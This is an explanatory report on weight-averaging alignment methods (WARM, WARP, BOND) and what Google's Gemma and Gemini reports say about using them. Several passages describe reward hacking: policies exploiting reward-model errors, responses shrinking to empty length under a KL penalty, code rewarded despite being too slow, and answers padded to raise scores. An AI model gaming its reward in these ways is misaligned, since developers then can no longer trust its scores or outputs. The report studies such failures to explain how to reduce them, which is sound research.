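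Ramé and colleagues call the additional computation "a feature rather than a bug". More computation had long improved pre-training, and they argue that WARP lets developers use it to improve alignment too. Their argument depends on whether the same computation would help less if used another way. The experiments show that policies with a fixed anchor stop improving, but they do not include a single policy trained with a moving anchor for 46,000 steps. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from merging and how much from longer training.

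The team also compares WARP to iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Several copies of a model help a person split a hard problem into easier ones and solve it. The model then learns from the combined answer, and the improved model helps with the next set of problems. WARP also combines several models into a better one and starts again from the result. But iterated amplification is meant to improve the training signal as the model improves, while WARP uses the same reward model in every round, so its policies can keep exploiting the same errors. Ramé and colleagues say that repeated rounds would need repeated safety assessments, and that WARP does not solve the other problems of RLHF.

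### Later tests of the anchor

In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler alternative to the fixed SFT anchor. They trained two SFT models with different random seeds, averaged their weights, and kept that average as the anchor throughout PPO training. The policy started from one of the two models. Even before reinforcement learning, the averaged model earned a higher reward than either original.

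The SALSA paper compares its method with ordinary PPO on three open models and three sets of prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. SALSA won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, but most comparisons were ties. The clearest evidence came from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, on which SALSA with Mistral 7B had 109 wins, 65 losses and 326 ties. Averaging more SFT models raised the win rate further, while penalising the KL from two SFT models separately did not beat PPO. The averaged weights therefore seem to matter, although ordinary PPO was a weak baseline that had barely improved on the SFT model.

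SALSA also created a new way to exploit the objective when the KL penalty was strong. Responses shrank towards zero length, because an empty response has a KL of zero from any anchor. SALSA's policy and anchor start as different models, so a normal response incurs a penalty from the beginning. WARP starts both with identical weights, which removes this initial incentive to shorten responses.

Zhang and Ba (2026) ran a more direct test in *EMA Policy Gradient*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search engine, with rewards for correct answers instead of a learned reward model. The model's average score over seven datasets rose from 5.9% to 31.2% with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, but only to 10.6% with their version of WARP.

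Zhang and Ba trace this failure to the form of the KL penalty. WARP subtracts one penalty for the whole response from its reward, so the update to each token also depends on how far all the later tokens have moved from the anchor. This matters more in long chains of reasoning. When they kept the moving anchor but applied the penalty to each token separately, the score rose to 34.8%, above GRPO with a fixed anchor. Estimating the KL from the probabilities of many candidate tokens at each position, not just the one generated, raised it to 42.3%. The moving anchor was therefore useful beyond chat training, though not with WARP's original penalty. As they describe it, the WARP baseline combines only the moving anchor and the whole-response penalty, so it provides no evidence about merging policies.

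### Later work on merging policies

Findings since 2024 conflict on how well policies merge after reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that every standard merging method made a pair of reinforcement-learning models worse, though the same methods improved a pair of SFT models. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) points to the sparsity of the task vectors, meaning that reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged. If only one of two policies has changed a weight, a plain average halves that change. WARP's spherical interpolation would keep about 71% of it at the midpoint of two perpendicular task vectors.

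*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning merged better than SFT models across different algorithms, base models and merging methods. The paper proposes that learning from the model's own responses reduces conflicts between tasks. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more limited success on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Merging specialist policies gave results statistically indistinguishable from training one policy on all the tasks, but the test was too noisy to detect a disadvantage of one or two tasks.

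These experiments used models trained for different tasks. WARP's problem is easier because its policies share a starting point, a set of prompts and a reward. The negative results don't contradict WARP's findings on Gemma, but they suggest that developers should check a merged policy before using it to start another round.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used differences between policies to suppress a known form of reward hacking. They trained programming models on two versions of a reward. The strict version required a program to pass every test, while the loose version used only tests with small inputs, so it also rewarded programs that were too slow for large ones. The difference between the two policies' weights then represented the tendency to write slow programs. Starting from the strict policy, the researchers moved the weights further away from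 the loose one:

θ(new) = θ(strict) + s · ( θ(strict) − θ(loose) )

As s increased, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat up to s = 0.5 and fell at more extreme values as the output became malformed. At s = 1, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as those from the strict policy. WARP's interpolation moves a policy back towards its starting point and weakens everything it has learned, good or bad. Zheng and colleagues could target one behaviour only because they already knew the exploit and could train a policy to use it.

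## What Google has said about use in Gemma and Gemini

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B, but that doesn't show that Google used WARP in any Gemma model it released. Researchers often test methods on a convenient model and may never use the resulting weights outside the paper. A technical report on a released model is better evidence if the developer names the method as part of the training recipe. Most of the people who developed WARM and WARP also worked on Gemma, which makes adoption plausible but doesn't show how Google trained any particular model.

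### BOND and Gemma 1.1

In its account of Gemma 3, Google names WARM and WARP together with BOND (best-of-N distillation), a related method that was used in released models before the other two. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from best-of-N selection, the method used in the first WARM experiments. Picking the best of N responses works well but multiplies the computation for every answer by N. BOND trains the policy to give the kind of response that best-of-N would pick, but in a single attempt.

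To do that, the developer needs to know how best-of-N changes the odds of each response. Let p be the share of the original model's responses to the same prompt that score lower than response y. If ties are rare,

probability under best-of-N ≈ N · pᴺ⁻¹ · original probability

With N = 4, a response that beats 90% of the alternatives becomes 2.9 times as likely. One that beats half of them (p = 0.5) becomes half as likely, and one that beats only 10% becomes 0.004 times as likely.

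Sessa and colleagues show that this is also the solution to the usual RLHF objective if log p replaces the reward and β equals 1/(N − 1). This reward depends on how a response ranks, not on its raw score. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 99th raises it from −0.69 to −0.01, while a response at the 1st percentile gets −4.6. The policy therefore gains more from avoiding bad responses than from seeking extreme scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND more robust to reward hacking. However, using ranks can't correct a reward model that ranks the wrong response first. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, best-of-N will select them and BOND will train the policy to write them.

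The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three responses per prompt, two from an anchor model and one from the policy. The policy learns to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses, and it receives a penalty of log 16, about 2.8, if its own response scores below both. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is 0.69, the magnitude of log 0.5. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's weights, as in WARP, so the gains compound. Choosing the better of two responses from a model that already matches best-of-two is equivalent to best-of-four, and ten perfect rounds would reach best-of-1,024.

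On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. Using a moving average as the anchor kept the KL lower than resetting the anchor to the current policy every 50 steps, and the reward rose just as fast.

Those experiments used Gemma for testing, but Sessa and colleagues also state that Google used J-BOND to fine-tune the released Gemma 1.1 models, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. If Google used the version of J-BOND in the paper, Gemma 1.1 was already trained with a moving anchor. That may be why the WARP team's single policy with a moving anchor did no better than Gemma 1.1 in the comparisons with Mistral's models.

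### Gemma 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) has one sentence under the heading "Model merging", which cites the WARP paper: "We average different models obtained by running our pipeline with different hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate. The WARM paper isn't in the references.

This is evidence that the training recipe included averaging policies, but not that it used all of WARP. Google DeepMind doesn't mention spherical merging, interpolation back towards the starting weights or repeated rounds. Averaging models from runs with different settings is closer to model soups than to WARP, whose runs differed only in the order of their prompts.

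After describing supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, Google DeepMind also writes that "we average the models obtained after each phase", which is harder to interpret. It could mean that the team averaged several SFT models and, separately, several RLHF models, or that they averaged an SFT model with an RLHF model, which would resemble WARP's step back towards its starting point. Gemma 2's RLHF algorithm was "similar" to Gemma 1.1's, so it probably used a moving anchor too.

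Google DeepMind doesn't say that it averaged reward models for Gemma 2. WARM would have been an attractive alternative to an ensemble because it produces a single averaged model. The Gemma 2 reward model was about ten times the size of the policy, so an ensemble of six would have had about sixty times as many parameters as the policy.

Google did not publish a test of what merging contributed to Gemma 2. The report's ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, cover distillation, attention, network depth and prompt formatting, but none compares a merged Gemma 2 with an unmerged one.

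### Gemma 3

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that Google has used versions of WARM and WARP in released models. It describes a reinforcement-learning phase "based on improved versions of BOND, WARM … and WARP", citing all three papers, and states that the rewards included weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. The Gemma 3 models range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

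The report gives no details of the improvements, such as how many reward models or policies the team averaged, how it merged them or how many rounds it ran. An outside developer therefore could not reproduce this part of the recipe or check how closely it follows the two papers.

The averaged reward models were only one source of feedback. The team also ran the models' code and based rewards on the results, and it rewarded math answers that matched a known solution. Before reinforcement learning, the models had learned to reproduce a larger instruction-tuned model's output probabilities, a method called distillation.

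Gemma 3 improved greatly on Gemma 2, and some of the scores suggest where the gains came from. The table compares the two 27-billion-parameter models before and after post-training, which runs from distillation by the teacher to reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2, pre-trained | Gemma 3, pre-trained | Gemma 2, final | Gemma 3, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 42.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 89.0 |
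| HumanEval (programming) | 51.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 87.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

On HumanEval, the new pre-trained model scored slightly lower than the old one, but the final model scored 36 points higher. Most of the gain on MATH also came after pre-training. Post-training evidently improved a great deal, but WARM may have had little to do with it, because a computer can check answers to coding and math problems. The new rewards and the teacher are more obvious explanations, and WARP could also have contributed.

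Human preferences are closer to what WARM is meant to capture. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous responses, the rating of the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 1220 to 1338. That gap corresponds to the higher-rated model winning about 66% of comparisons. But this gain also reflects different pre-training, a teacher and several kinds of reward. Google DeepMind ran ablations on attention, context length, teacher size and image processing, but none on post-training, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of WARM or WARP from the rest.

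### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) does not mention WARM, WARP, BOND or model merging of any kind, and it cites none of the three papers. It describes post-training mainly as "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" with an added thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The simplest reading of "similar" is that Google kept some form of the Gemma 3 recipe, though it could have dropped any one component. The thinking mode is a plausible reason to change WARP in particular, since Zhang and Ba found WARP's whole-response penalty poorly suited to long reasoning. Google DeepMind doesn't say which penalty it used for Gemma 4, or whether it merged policies at all.

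### What the author lists add

WARM has seven authors and WARP has ten. Most of them appear among the contributors to all three Gemma reports:

| Report | WARM | WARP | WARM authors listed | WARP authors listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Not named | Cited for merging | 6 of 7 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 | Named in recipe | Named in recipe | 7 of 7 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma 4 | Not named | Not named | 6 of 7 | 8 of 10 |

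The overlap in authors is nearly the same for Gemma 4 as for Gemma 3, so it doesn't show whether Google kept using the methods. It makes the statement about Gemma 3 more credible, though. Ramé, Ferret, Vieillard and Cideron, who all co-wrote WARM, were among the Gemma 3 report's joint first authors, and two other WARM co-authors led technical work on the model. They were in a position to know whether the recipe included their methods, but they also had an interest in citing them, which is another reason to want an ablation.

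### Gemini

There is much less evidence that Google used WARM or WARP in Gemini, its main commercial model family. The WARM and WARP papers mention Gemini only as an example of an AI assistant. Their main experiments used PaLM and Gemma models, so they don't show that the methods were even tested on Gemini.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) doesn't cite WARM, WARP or BOND. Its section on post-training is two paragraphs long and names no reinforcement-learning algorithm. Google mentions "algorithmic changes" that made longer training runs more stable but doesn't explain them, so they may or may not include weight averaging. With so little detail, the lack of a citation is weak evidence that Google didn't use WARM or WARP, and a report from 2025 can't establish how Google trained later versions.

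Google gives more detail about rewards in the report. It says that it gave reinforcement learning more computation and focused on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". Verifiable rewards come from checks, such as running a program or comparing an answer with the correct one, while generative rewards come from a language model's assessment.

WARM cannot be used when a simple check supplies the reward, because there are no reward-model weights to average. Reward hacking is still possible, as happened with the slow programs in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. The solution in such cases is a better test, because averaging copies of the same weak test would change nothing.

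It is less clear whether WARM applies to generative rewards. In its section on safety training, Google describes a "Critic", a model prompted to grade responses against written criteria. Developers can improve it by rewriting the criteria, without collecting more preference data. If they only change the prompt of an existing model, there are no separate training runs to average. They could average several critics fine-tuned from the same starting weights, but the WARM experiments tested only models that output a score.

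Google still used a learned reward model alongside the Critic. This "Data Reward Model" was trained on human preferences, often comparisons between several responses to one prompt. WARM was designed for this sort of model, and Google could have averaged several versions of it, but the report doesn't mention doing so. The move towards other kinds of reward narrows the part of training in which WARM can help. It matters less for WARP, which averages policies and can work with any kind of reward.

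### Safety claims

In the Gemma reports, Google DeepMind doesn't credit WARM or WARP with reducing reward hacking or harmful outputs. It says that it filtered the pre-training data for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to steer both models away from undesirable behaviour. It comes closest to making a link when it lists averaged reward models among the Gemma 3 rewards meant to improve helpfulness and several skills "while minimizing model harmfulness". But that phrase describes the purpose of the whole set of rewards, and Google DeepMind doesn't attribute any measured improvement to averaging.

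Sessa and colleagues come closer to making such a claim for BOND. They cite Gemma 1.1's advantage over Mistral 7B in safety and instruction following as an example of the performance J-BOND led to. But the two models came from different companies and differed in far more than the algorithm.

It is hard to credit Gemma 2's results to any one component, because Google DeepMind changed the pre-training, the fine-tuning data and the reward model between Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2, in addition to merging policies. Human raters compared both models' responses to safety prompts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Counting ties as half a win, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 scored 42.8% and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 57.8%. On RealToxicity, an automated test of toxic language, the average score worsened slightly, from 8.04 to 8.25 (lower is better).

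Human raters judged Gemma 3's responses to a large set of artificial prompts designed to provoke harmful content, and Google DeepMind reported a low rate of violations. For Gemma 4, it reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. It ran the Gemma 4 tests without external safety filters, so the results reflect the models themselves. It attributes the improvements to data filtering and unspecified measures during training.

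These tests also count only responses that break rules on subjects such as hate speech, dangerous instructions and sexual content, so they don't measure reward hacking. Padding an answer to raise its reward model score breaks none of those rules. A Gemma model could therefore have a very low violation rate and still have learned to exploit its reward.
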